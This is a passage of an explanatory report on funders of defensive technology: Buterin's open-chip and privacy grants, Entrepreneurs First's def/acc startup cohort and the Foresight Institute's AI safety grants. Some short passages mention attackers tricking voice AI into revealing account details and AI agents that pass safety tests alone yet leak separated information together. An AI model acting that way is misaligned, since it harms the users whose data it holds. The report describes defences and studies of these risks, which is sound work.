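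Buterin expects specialist auditors, journalists and civic groups to do most of the inspecting for ordinary buyers. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that none is enough on its own. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open designs that inspectors can check by imaging, circuits that hide or double-check their calculations, and "physical unclonable functions", which uniquely identify each chip by tiny variations from manufacturing.

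### Vensa and the open chips that already exist

Vensa is Buterin's main attempt to solve this problem. Yellow calls it a philanthropic organization for open silicon, meant for devices where security matters most. Flashbots mentioned "Vitalik's new Vensa effort" in October 2025, so it predates the 16,384-ether commitment. The amount he has given it is not public, and it does not appear to have released a chip by late 2026. A successful Vensa chip would protect against a manufacturer or middleman hiding a back door in the hardware. Thieves have already tampered with hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, by adding parts that could transmit the owner's recovery phrase.

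Other groups are well ahead of it. OpenTitan, an open design for the chip that checks a computer's software as it starts, is already in Chromebooks, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). In May 2026 the standards body GlobalPlatform launched Pavona, a library of open security designs whose founding members include Meta and Qualcomm. Huang has made the Baochip-1x. His post *Baochip-1x* reports that he had handed out hundreds of samples and expected to have a few thousand chips for sale. He raised no venture capital; the company Crossbar let him put his own processor in unused space on a chip it was already making, in return for his advice.

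None of this gives buyers everything Buterin asks for. The Baochip's processors are open, but its USB circuits, analogue parts and the connections between its components are closed. Huang argues that the closed parts only carry data and do not transform it, so a tester can compare what goes in with what comes out. He admits that this cannot rule out a back door. Advanced foundries also keep secret their process design kits, which contain the rules and component shapes that designers need for a particular factory. Designers who use these kits usually cannot publish the complete layout of their chips.

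Open kits exist for older processes. CoinGape lists examples at 130 and 180 nanometres, and a partial one at 55. SkyWater, which offers one of the 130-nanometre kits, calls it an experimental preview that is not ready for production. Buterin considers about 25 nanometres a realistic long-term goal. Such chips would be too slow for demanding AI work but good enough for wallets and much everyday computing. Huang thinks a fully open supply chain able to sell competitive chips could take more than a decade to build.

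There is a good case for charitable funding of open security chips, because certification rules discourage openness. Under the Common Criteria standard, as Huang understands it, evaluators estimate how much effort an attack would take, so a chip scores lower if public code makes a flaw easier to find. Banks and governments buy certified chips, so a company that publishes its design may lose its biggest customers. But industry already pays for processor designs, so Vensa would do more good with open layouts and manufacturing than with another one.

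### ucritter and air-quality sensing

Buterin also named ucritter, which Crypto Valley Journal describes only by its privacy techniques. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them.

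The last of these has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that publishes a noisy result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which makes the statistics less accurate.

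Air-quality monitoring, which Buterin named separately, shows why someone might want differential privacy. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a sensor in a bedroom reveals when somebody is at home. With differential privacy, a city could publish average readings for a district without exposing any household's routine. The monitors would warn people about stale air, in which infections spread more easily. Balvi had already paid for some of these monitors.

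In his announcement, Buterin mentioned recent versions of ucritter with the privacy features built in, so some form of it existed by January 2026. He gave no budget for ucritter or the air-quality work, and neither has a published evaluation.

### Session and SimpleX

In late November 2025, two months before the larger commitment, Buterin gave 128 ether, worth a little under $400,000, to each of two messaging apps, Session and SimpleX. Widely used apps such as Signal and WhatsApp already encrypt the text of messages, but Buterin also wanted progress on letting people open an account without anyone's permission and on hiding metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when.

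Users can sign up for Session without a phone number. It passes each message through several independently run servers, so no single server can identify both the sender and the recipient. SimpleX gives its users no permanent identifier and sets up a separate message queue for each contact, which makes it harder for a server to map someone's acquaintances. Both designs protect against governments, companies and criminals who collect contact records in bulk.

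Buterin conceded that neither app was perfect. Hiding metadata requires many independent servers, which are harder to run well than a single company's. Users also expect their messages on every device they own. Both apps existed before he funded them, so their availability since then does not show what the grants achieved.

### AI attackers or crypto users

Buterin classes this work as cyber defence in his d/acc essays. AI can search for software flaws and write convincing personal messages much more cheaply than people can. Audited software has fewer flaws for attackers to find, and a messenger that keeps no contact records gives fraudsters less to copy. Keeping data on people's own devices would remove some of the large databases that attract thieves. The Foresight Institute's call for local computing includes the same aim. Ilhan and colleagues add that AI has made advanced chips critical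 to national security, which would make a hidden back door more damaging.

The fit is weaker for Vensa. Swapping a chip requires physical access to a factory, a warehouse or a parcel, and AI doesn't make that much easier. An AI attacker would more likely exploit a software flaw or trick the owner into approving a payment, and an untampered chip would carry out the resulting instructions in either case. Open silicon mainly protects against states and organized criminals who can reach the supply chain, which are serious threats but predate modern AI.

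Cryptocurrency users also stand to gain first. The slogan of Buterin's November essay is "Not your silicon, not your keys", its main examples are wallets, and the foundation whose work he took over exists to support Ethereum. Buterin himself has shown some unease about this. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he regretted that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better", and cited Starlink, Signal and locally run AI models as technologies that did help. He urged developers to build "sanctuary technologies" that shelter people from governments and corporations. This aim is broader than protecting coins, but closer to privacy than to stopping an AI-enabled attack.

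Serving crypto users first can make sense. They can lose everything to one bad chip, so they have reason to pay for expensive early versions of chips that hospitals or schools might later buy at a lower price. OpenTitan's use in Chromebooks shows that an open security chip can reach ordinary buyers, though Vensa was not involved.

Openness may also help attackers who use AI, since they can search a published design for mistakes as easily as its defenders can. Defenders can send out a software fix within days, but a flaw in a finished chip often stays until the owner replaces the device, so chip designers need to find mistakes before manufacture. Funding early audits, including audits by AI, would therefore protect better against AI-enabled attacks than publishing the layout alone.

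## Entrepreneurs First and its startup programme for defensive technology

Buterin funds defensive technologies through donations. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the London investor Entrepreneurs First (EF), believed that new companies could build many of them and make money doing so. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (20 May 2024), he announced a small programme for founders who wanted to try, and promised to run it himself.

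Clifford had recently returned from government work. According to his website, he led the design of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. He then took leave from EF to help lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments discussed the risks of such models. On his return, he asked himself what he could do about those risks from the private sector.

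### The spear and the shield

Clifford sees two ways to deal with a dangerous technology. Governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or builders can "strengthen the shield" by developing better defences. He illustrates the second with Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, which he thinks would end after a few pages if countries had better missile defence. He does not expect technology alone to be enough, but he argues that defences are worth building whatever one thinks of regulation, because they are "close to a free lunch".

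Missile defence is an awkward example for Clifford's claim, because a country that could stop its enemy's missiles could also attack without fearing retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each side would otherwise have built more missiles to get through the other's defences. The claim is more plausible for vaccines and secure software, since one country's immunity to a disease, for example, doesn't threaten other countries.

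He thought def/acc was especially valuable for AI. He suggested that companies could work out how a world with millions or billions of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) can go well, and what governments will need against terrorists with much stronger cyber weapons. He also asked for tools that preserve a shared sense of reality, protect human agency, and prevent or detect pandemics.

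Clifford recommends Buterin's 2023 essay but does not repeat its demand for decentralization. A cyber tool that only a government can use would fit def/acc, whereas d/acc would also require the builders to consider how the government might use it against citizens. Clifford's question about human agency and his suggestion of "Community notes for everything" reflect some of Buterin's concern.

### From stipend to seed round

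EF chooses people before they have a company, and it actively seeks out candidates. *Entrepreneurs First*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says EF urges graduates to apply instead of joining Google or starting a doctorate. In *My time at Entrepreneur First* (2024), a member of the regular spring 2024 cohort recalls that James Richards of EF contacted them on LinkedIn, asked about their work, motives and personal circumstances, and encouraged them to apply. Interviews followed. Richards was later the contact for people interested in def/acc, so that programme probably recruited in much the same way.

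Many people don't get past the 12-week search for a co-founder, during which EF's stipend covers their living expenses. In *Entrepreneur First London* (2019), a member of an earlier cohort remembers staff telling newcomers that most of them would not finish.

EF had only an option to invest, so it could watch a pair of founders work together before deciding, and it spent only the stipends if it declined. If it invested, it paid $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, which valued the company at about $1.56 million, and another $125,000 through an "MFN SAFE".

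A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract that the startup investor Y Combinator introduced in 2013. An investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. A SAFE is not a loan, so the company owes no interest and has no repayment date. Many SAFEs have a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the money converts into shares. In the current standard form, the investor's percentage before the next investors add their money is the amount paid divided by the cap.

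An MFN SAFE normally starts without a cap. Its "most favoured nation" clause, named after a term in trade treaties, lets the holder adopt any better terms the company gives to a later SAFE investor. Suppose a company in EF's programme raises $500,000 from wealthy individuals on SAFEs capped at $5 million, which will convert into 10 percent. EF can claim the same cap, so its $125,000 will convert into 2.5 percent. Seed investors then pay $2 million for 20 percent of the company.

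| Stage | From the first $125,000 | From the SAFE | EF's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF invests | 8% | No shares yet | 8% |
| All SAFEs convert | 7% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Seed investors buy 20% | 5.6% | 2% | 7.6% |

EF's first stake shrinks at each step because the company issues new shares to others. At the seed investors' price, EF's second $125,000 would have bought only 1.25 percent, so the clause gives it an extra 0.75 percent of the company in this example. The founders benefit too, because they don't have to agree with EF on a price for the second investment when their company is 12 weeks old and almost impossible to value.

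Because of the size of these stakes, EF cannot afford to back companies whose defences are useful but have only a small market. If it invested $250,000 in each of ten companies and nine failed, the tenth would have to be worth about $33 million for a 7.6 percent stake to recover the money, before counting any stipends.

After investing, EF worked with each company for 12 more weeks to prepare it for a seed round, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Founders could spend this period in San Francisco. EF says its companies typically raise $1 million to $7 million within a couple of weeks of pitching at its demo day there.

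### What was different about the def/acc cohort

Clifford also opened the programme to a very small number of teams that already had a company. They would follow the same course but receive the investment upfront, so EF gave up its 12-week trial of these founders. This made sense for defensive technology, where somebody might already have a promising prototype and lack only money and introductions. Applications closed on 17 July, and participants had to join by 2 September 2024.

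Clifford promised to advise every team that EF funded. He also recruited Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser. The other advisers included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Several advisers had worked in or close to government, which could help startups selling mainly to health or security agencies. Clifford did not say how much time each had agreed to give.

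Microsoft offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 each in Azure cloud credits, which they could use to train and run AI models. In return, it became the programme's exclusive cloud partner. EF's general offer now includes the same amount, so the credits are no longer specific to defensive startups. Microsoft's description of def/acc also included protecting democratic values and open institutions, an aim that Clifford's post had not spelled out.

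### The companies that may have come from it

Neither Clifford nor Microsoft named any of the cohort's companies. Two EF interns, Prince and Josh, later wrote that the cohort had "created companies building defensive technologies", but they gave no names either. EF's demo-day lists do not mark companies as def/acc. The dates and products of the companies discussed here suggest that they were part of the cohort, but do not prove it.

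Founders who started on 2 September 2024 and completed both stages would have finished in mid-February 2025, too late for Entrepreneurs First's January demo day. None of the 11 companies that EF listed for that event worked on cyber defence, pandemics or AI security. A later EF list fits the timetable better. It has more than 20 companies, most in fields such as advertising, games and medicine. Three sell security or military technology: HelmGuard AI, Mutable Tactics and Parakeet Security.

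HelmGuard has the fullest public record. Entrepreneurs First (EF) says the company's founders are John Daley, who led a $200 million cybersecurity deal at the data company Palantir, and Jack Miller, an AI researcher. They started HelmGuard in 2024. At demo day, EF described it as a cybersecurity platform tailored to each customer's staff and AI systems, and said it had pilots at financial firms and four deals close to signing.

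By September 2026 the product had changed. SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* describes a platform for governance, risk and compliance as well as security, with AI agents that collect signs of risk from a customer's computer systems and assess them. EF took part in the $7.3 million seed round. Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million* adds that the customers are in finance, insurance, healthcare and industry, and that the software also reviews risks from their suppliers. In a job advertisement, HelmGuard claims revenue of at least $1 million and expects companies to move existing risk-management budgets to products like its own.

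HelmGuard also monitors the behaviour of other AI agents, which is close to Clifford's first question. The compliance work is a weaker fit because customers may buy it mainly to satisfy an auditor, though it may prevent an attack if they repair the faults it finds. No independent test shows how many attacks HelmGuard has prevented.

Mutable Tactics makes AI software for groups of military robots. EF reported that the company had beaten 75 teams, including large defence contractors, in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. Tech.eu's *Mutable Tactics* records a first round of €1.7 million in March 2026, from investors including EF and the UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The funding record does not show whether any armed force has bought the software.

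Mutable Tactics' main product, Mastermind, lets one operator coordinate several robots, and Founderlodge's *Mutable Tactics* (2026) lists "increased combat effectiveness" first among the benefits. Stopping incoming drones is plainly defensive, but software that coordinates robots in general could help an attacking army just as much. The company may therefore not meet the definition of defensive technology, even if it came from the def/acc programme. Clifford's definition allows military work, and he gave no rule for excluding products that are useful for both attack and defence.

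Parakeet Security offered protection for voice AI, programs that hold spoken conversations with customers. An attacker might try to trick such a program into revealing someone's account details. In a demo day pitch to investors, EF credited the company with six pilots, nine design partnerships and $250,000 of possible deals. These figures don't show whether Parakeet later raised money or is still in business in 2026.

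Asymmetric Security is also in EF's portfolio, but its dates fit the cohort less well because its founders started it in 2025, after the cohort should have finished looking for co-founders. The company uses AI for digital forensics, the work of finding out how an intruder entered a computer system and what they did there. SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* names Susa Ventures as the lead investor and does not mention EF. In a March 2026 job advertisement, *Founding Engineer*, the company claimed that its platform had helped responders handle hundreds of attacks.

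Asymmetric Security is also building training scenarios to make AI developers' models better at cyber defence. This could protect far more people than its own product does, because everyone using a popular model would have access to the skill. But training a model to trace intruders might also make it better at helping them hide.

No company on the later demo-day list presented itself as a pandemic defence, even though Clifford had asked for such companies and recruited two prominent figures from Britain's Covid response. EF does back biotechnology, and the same list includes ChronosDx, which was developing a chip to detect tiny traces of disease in under 20 minutes. The chip might help to identify an outbreak early, but ChronosDx was testing it with laboratories and diagnostics companies, which already buy such tools.

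### What the survivors cannot show

Judging the programme requires knowing how many people EF admitted, how many companies they formed, which of these EF funded, and which have since closed. The launch post and demo-day lists give none of these numbers. The demo-day lists also leave out people who never found a co-founder, pairs that EF declined to fund, and companies that closed during the second 12 weeks. Three companies would be a much more impressive result from a dozen participants than from sixty.

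The gaps could include successes as well as failures. An existing team that joined with a product might have raised its seed round before the others reached demo day. EF may also have funded a defensive company whose one-line description doesn't show that its product is defensive. Publishing the names of the cohort's companies, including those that closed, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

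### Whether EF ran it again

EF seems to have run only one def/acc cohort, though it evidently considered running more, since Microsoft invited readers to register their interest in "future cohorts". Clifford refers to a single programme in 2024. EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First* advertised EF's spring 2025 programme in London to founders of any "globally important company", and EnSpire Oxford used the same general pitch for the summer. EF's offer in July 2026 did not mention def/acc.

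That 2026 offer still provides up to $250,000 once founders form a company. It replaces the stipend with a grant for which EF takes no shares, and it also offers up to $5 million in later rounds. EF now looks for people who want to build a company in the United States. This could suit a cybersecurity firm but is less suitable for founders who hope to sell outbreak detection to British health agencies.

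Some interest in defensive companies continued inside EF. Prince and Josh organized a 12-hour AI security hackathon near the end of their internship, probably in 2025. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. Each team had to build something that contributed to AI safety and could grow into a business large enough for venture capital. The interns thought that many safety researchers would make good founders, but admitted that it is hard to keep a company's pursuit of profit in line with safety. EF tolerated the event but did not pay for it. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety organization, provided most of the money, and two other organizations in the field also contributed.

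Clifford gave the opening talk at the hackathon, but by then he had taken on government work. In 2024 the government asked him to write a national plan for AI, and he then served as the prime minister's AI adviser until summer 2025. If the cohort kept to its timetable, its companies were looking for their first outside investors while he was working for the government.

In September 2026 Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that within a week he stepped down as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the British government. He remains non-executive chair of Entrepreneurs First. De la Maza writes in *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role* that he spends one day a week in that job, part of it on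 EF's most promising AI companies.

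## The Foresight Institute's grants, shared workspaces and Existential Hope programme

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit, funds research that may never have a customer, whereas Entrepreneurs First can back only companies that might reach a large market. Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute* lists the institute's mission as supporting science that is "too ambitious or interdisciplinary for legacy institutions".

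Christine Peterson and others founded the institute in 1986 around Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The book paired nanotechnology, or building machines atom by atom, with AI that would design them. Foresight stayed tiny for decades. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax returns, shows that revenue rose from about $500,000 in 2020 to $9.4 million in 2024.

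Foresight shares d/acc's worry about concentrated power. Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, argues that most scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon leave one government, one company or a runaway AI in control. According to the institute's mid-2025 newsletter *New $5M RFPs, tickets for Vision Weekend, grants deadline*, she wants more study of "multipolar" futures, in which many people and AI systems share power.

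### From three research areas to two shared offices

The Foresight Institute's grants began in August 2023, three months before Buterin published *My techno-optimism*. The institute expected to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year for AI safety work in three areas it considered neglected. The first area was neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain accurate enough to behave like the original. The second was security, which covered cryptography and other ways to protect AI systems. The third was multi-agent research, which used games and simulations to study how groups of AI systems could cooperate without colluding.

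The first ten projects received a total of $440,000, although the Foresight Institute believed they could have made good use of $2.4 million. It also lacked the money to fund 12 other applicants it considered worth supporting.

In November 2024, Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* raised planned yearly funding to between $1.5 million and $2 million and added a category for automating research and forecasting. Two months later, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $5 million a year. The 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, suggests that the extra money came from a single non-cash gift of $4.5 million, nearly half of that year's revenue.

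The same return shows that Foresight paid $1.47 million in grants in 2024. When Foresight wrote in its mid-2025 newsletter that "We give out $5M in grants each year", it was therefore describing a plan rather than an established record. The latest return ProPublica lists is for 2024, so the 2025 total is unconfirmed.

The Foresight Institute also became more specific about the proposals it wanted. In May 2025, its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) discouraged general proposals and strongly prioritized requested topics. The newsletter counted 39 of these topics.

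The larger change was the two Nodes that Foresight Institute announced, in Berlin and the San Francisco Bay Area, to mark its 40th anniversary. They would offer free desks and computing power, which people could request with or without a grant. Granted AI, a directory of grants, gave 1 April 2026 as the opening date for both. Foresight has since added an "xNode" in Cape Town, which it runs with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

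| When | Planned total per year | Usual size of a grant | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | $44,000 on average for the first ten | Three areas of AI safety |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | Not stated | Automated research and forecasting added |
| January 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Much larger budget |
| June 2026 | About $3 million | $10,000–$100,000 | Grants tied to the Nodes, with longevity and nanotechnology among seven areas |
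| Autumn 2026 | Not stated | $30,000–$100,000 | Three calls, and compulsory open-source results |

The June 2026 figures come from Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. On those terms, $3 million would pay for 30 grants of $100,000, 300 grants of $10,000, or about 68 grants at the $44,000 average of the first ten projects. If Foresight still spends $3 million a year, its new minimum of about $30,000 means it could make between 30 and 100 grants a year.

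### How applicants get a grant in 2026

The autumn version of *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invites people to apply for money, office space, computing power or any combination of these. Foresight's staff first check whether an application fits a call for proposals and is good enough to go further. They send strong applications to outside technical advisers and may follow up with written questions or a short call. If the applicant agrees, Foresight may also pass the application to Lightcone Commons, which can consider it for additional funding.

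Reviewers look for projects that reduce existential risk from AI and produce concrete results within one to three years. They prefer applicants who use AI to automate their work instead of asking for a large team. Successful applicants submit an itemized budget and report their progress periodically. Foresight pays most grants in one sum, but it can split larger grants into instalments and withhold the next payment until the grantee has finished the previous stage.

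Grantees must now publish their code, data and other outputs as open source. In June, Foresight only preferred this and accepted "specific reasons" for not doing so. The new rule is simpler than Buterin's "maximal viable open-source", but it could cause trouble in security research, because a program that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders until someone fixes them. For-profit companies may apply, but they must explain why they need a grant and cannot keep the funded code private.

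Foresight strongly prioritizes people who will work regularly from San Francisco or Berlin, or at least visit for periods of concentrated work. It argues that the value of a Node comes from what colleagues do together between scheduled events.

### Local computers, AI insurance and brain emulation

In one of its three autumn calls, Foresight asks for computers that individuals or communities own and control. Its *Local Compute* states that five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from them may expose private data, face higher prices or lose access. Foresight wants, for example, a small cluster that an average person could set up at home, with software that non-experts can run and a plan to cover the cost by selling spare capacity. Such a machine would spread power, which is a goal of d/acc, but Foresight concedes that open computing can also be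 dangerous.

The call on coordination and accountability covers AI agents that monitor one another, tests of when human control improves a decision, and insurance against harm from AI. Insurance could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but the worst harms are larger than any insurer could pay. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the expected claim is $10 million a year, so a premium based on it would reflect only 1 percent of the expected harm. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* acknowledges this gap and suggests studying catastrophe bonds, funds that developers share, and liability for near misses.

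Foresight's call for projects in *AI-first science* covers nanotechnology, whole brain emulation, and ways to replace ageing tissue or preserve whole bodies until medicine improves. Its defensive argument is strongest for brain emulation. The call presents a human-like digital mind as an alternative to misaligned AI, one that people might find easier to understand and to align with their values. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and an emulated person could have bad motives like any other person.

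### What grantees did with the money

Foresight's public lists give grantees' names and institutions, but not the size or purpose of each grant. Its 2024 tax return gives the amounts of grants to American organizations, but describes nearly all of these grants only as a "research grant". The nine research grants averaged about $83,000. In a few cases, the money can be traced to results.

Joel Pyykkö, an independent researcher, and Roland Pihlakas built Aintelope, a benchmark that places several AI agents in simulated games. Other researchers can use it as a common test of how agents interact. The project falls within the multi-agent area and suits a small grant because two people can build a benchmark like this without a laboratory.

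Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, another grantee, published a review of multi-agent security. It sets out open problems and classifies the threats that arise when AI agents interact. Two agents may each pass a safety test alone and still cause harm together, for example by sharing information that their owners meant to keep separate. The review can help engineers find threats they have not yet tested for. According to the mid-2025 newsletter, he was seeking collaborators for the next version.

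Kris Ganjam, Ben Moskowitz and Logan Collins won $10,000 at a workshop on AI and longevity attended by 180 people. They planned an AI model that would predict which genes were active in a cell from its shape. Such a model could help people who grow replacement tissue, but it has no obvious use against an attacker or an epidemic.

The University of Pennsylvania received $100,000 in 2024. Foresight's list includes two researchers there, Konrad Kording and Eva Dyer, and the tax return does not show which of them the money was for. FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, received $107,110, and MATS Research, which trains people to enter the field, received $70,000. Neither Foresight's list nor the return links these sums to a particular paper or trainee. Foresight collects progress updates from its grantees and could fill many of these gaps by publishing a sentence or two from each.

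### The case for small, fast grants

When Foresight started the programme, it wanted a quick process so that projects could "spin up and experiment easily". A researcher with an untested idea often has no results to show a large funder. A few months of paid work can produce a first result or show, before much is lost, that the idea doesn't work.

Spreading money across many small grants makes a funder more likely to back a good idea early. Suppose one early idea in twenty deserves much more support, and nobody can tell which in advance. Dividing $3 million into 60 grants of $50,000 gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the good ideas, compared with 14 percent for three grants of $1 million. The advantage disappears if $50,000 is too little to show whether an idea works, or if no larger funder takes over afterwards.

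Foresight's grants have become slower. In 2023 people could apply at any time. By late 2024 Foresight had quarterly deadlines and made decisions within eight weeks. Applications for the latest call closed on 31 October 2026, and Foresight expected to take about three months to decide, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027. In 2025 it still described its $10,000 longevity and nanotechnology awards as "fast grants", but its new minimum is $30,000.

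Small grants are also expensive to administer. When Foresight sought more donations for the programme in 2023, it planned to spend 20 percent of them on assessment, legal checks and similar costs. At that rate, the average early grant of $44,000 would require another $11,000 for overhead.

### Hardware, longevity and the two cities

A $100,000 grant can pay for computers for a prototype, but not for developing a new chip or building a factory. Balvi's $9.4 million for germicidal ultraviolet at the University of Maryland was three times the yearly total Foresight planned in June 2026. Cheaper projects have also been underfunded, with the first ten receiving about 18 percent of what Foresight thought they could spend well.

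Foresight's grants can only start most hardware projects, whose success then depends on someone with more money. Foresight does allow larger grants for the right project, and it lends computers and desks that grantees would otherwise have to buy. Some hardware developers also find a partner to bear the main cost, as Huang did for the Baochip-1x. For local computing, a prototype may be enough to attract customers or investors.

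The spread into longevity and nanotechnology is harder to defend as AI safety. In June 2026 Foresight exempted those areas from its AI safety criteria and gave them smaller grants, reserving the larger ones for safety work. The autumn rules nearly reverse this, with smaller grants for projects on human empowerment and AI insurance and larger ones for areas including nanotechnology, brain emulation and longevity. Foresight has also dropped the separate area for AI that finds and repairs security flaws, which was the closest match to Buterin's cyber defence.

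Foresight has supported nanotechnology since its founding and never promised to fund only defence, though it does invite work on defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Its donors may also value longer lives for their own sake. But its argument for funding longevity is odd. Foresight thinks ageing "might not be that difficult" to solve if the arrival of highly capable AI goes well, and it wants people alive today to survive until then. On that reasoning, an extra dollar for making AI go well would help with longevity too. A donor who cares mainly about d/acc would do better to ask which areas a gift will support than to judge Foresight by its total funding.

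Foresight's preference for people who can work in San Francisco or Berlin fits poorly with its aim of decentralizing AI. Both cities are expensive, and researchers with families or visa problems may be unable to move there. Two-fifths of the grant money Foresight paid in 2024, $596,000, went outside the United States, so many people elsewhere received funding under the earlier rules. For those who cannot move, Foresight offers short visits, pays for travel to workshops and supports independent Nodes in other regions, the first of them in Cape Town. By late November 2026 the Nodes had been open for only about eight months, too short to show whether shared workspaces produce better research than the same money sent to people where they already live.

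It is hardest to credit Foresight for a grantee's work when the grantee has larger donors. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* reports $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grantmaking alone, more than a hundred times what Foresight paid FAR.AI in 2024. Open Philanthropy had separately recommended $645,750 for several of FAR.AI's research projects. If FAR.AI publishes a good paper, Foresight's money may have made no difference.

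A small grant can still decide whether a project happens, because large donors often restrict their gifts to particular work. To prove this, Foresight would need to show what the grantee would have done without the grant. This is easier to show for an independent researcher with one source of income, which gives Foresight a reason to prefer such applicants over well-known laboratories.

### Existential Hope and its two AI futures

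Existential Hope is Foresight's programme for imagining good long-term futures, as a counterpart to the study of existential risk. It was active by February 2023, when it held a day of discussions in San Francisco. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes discussions on topics from AI in education and conflict resolution to settlements beyond Earth. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists support for the programme. The Future of Life Institute had received part of Buterin's SHIB two years earlier, but its grant list does not connect that gift to its support for Existential Hope.

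Foresight also teaches a course in which people design a world for 2035. They practise "backcasting", starting from a future they want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. In 2025 the best world won $1,000, and there were four prizes of $500 for institutions, images or videos.

The programme's most detailed work is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios published in August 2025 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who runs Existential Hope. They interviewed or took comments from 13 people for each scenario. Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl and Soham Sankaran of PopVax contributed to the d/acc scenario. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, not predictions or endorsements.

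In the tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The hope is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI while remaining under control. The scenario also includes public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, giving them an income even if AI took over much paid work.

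The d/acc scenario relies on many local systems that can keep working when others fail. A neighbourhood's solar panels and batteries earn money by serving the main grid, and during a blackout they disconnect from it and power the neighbourhood. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. One stated drawback is that richer communities could afford better backup than poor ones.

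The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who left the best comments on related questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some of the most useful criticism came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who pointed out that batteries are far too expensive for several days of storage, that growing food under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialize than pursue several careers, as they do in the scenario.

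The same reader doubted that tool AI was popular, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own forum survey had voted to ban AI agents. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as a temporary arrangement that would give society time to prepare for AGI. The survey implied a permanent ban, so its result is compatible with the experts' view.

### Whether positive visions steer research

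Foresight argues that people can pursue only futures they have thought of, and that public discussion focuses on a few, mostly a race to AGI or control by a central power. A detailed description of an alternative identifies the technologies it needs, so researchers can choose to work on them and funders can request work on them.

d/acc offers some support. Clifford adapted the name for his programme at Entrepreneurs First, but his government work had already given him reasons to act. Balvi predates Buterin's essay, and Foresight had already begun funding security and multipolar AI. The essay gave these funders a common vocabulary, and there is less evidence that it changed what they funded.

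*Engines of Creation* set out an unusually vivid vision of nanotechnology, which had Foresight to promote it and prizes for progress towards it. Forty years later, in its call for AI-first science, Foresight admits that nanotechnology "has been lagging behind" AI. It blames a lack of support for work that crosses too many disciplines for universities and is too early for investors. The vision kept a community together, which may yet prove valuable, but it did not create the institutions or funding that the research needed. AI, which Drexler had paired with nanotechnology, advanced much faster with large companies paying for it.

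Scenarios may have more influence when someone has already agreed to use them. GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* as a shared baseline for planning across departments, so an outsider could look for its effects in later policies. AI Pathways has no such official audience, though Foresight could act on it. The 2026 call for local computers fits the d/acc scenario well, but Foresight's earliest grants already favoured decentralized AI, so the scenario and the call may both reflect a view it already held.

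Foresight could test the claim that the scenarios steer research by sending them to a random half of the people who register for a call for proposals. Reviewers who don't know which applicants received the scenarios would then compare the proposals. If the claim is right, the two groups should propose noticeably different projects.

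## Pop-up cities and conferences as places where projects begin

The Foresight Institute runs permanent hubs so that researchers can work near one another. In pop-up cities, people also live together, but only for a few weeks or months. Organizers claim that this leads to projects that would not begin at an ordinary conference. Buterin started the first pop-up city, Zuzalu, in March 2023, eight months before he published the essay that introduced d/acc.

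### Two months in Montenegro

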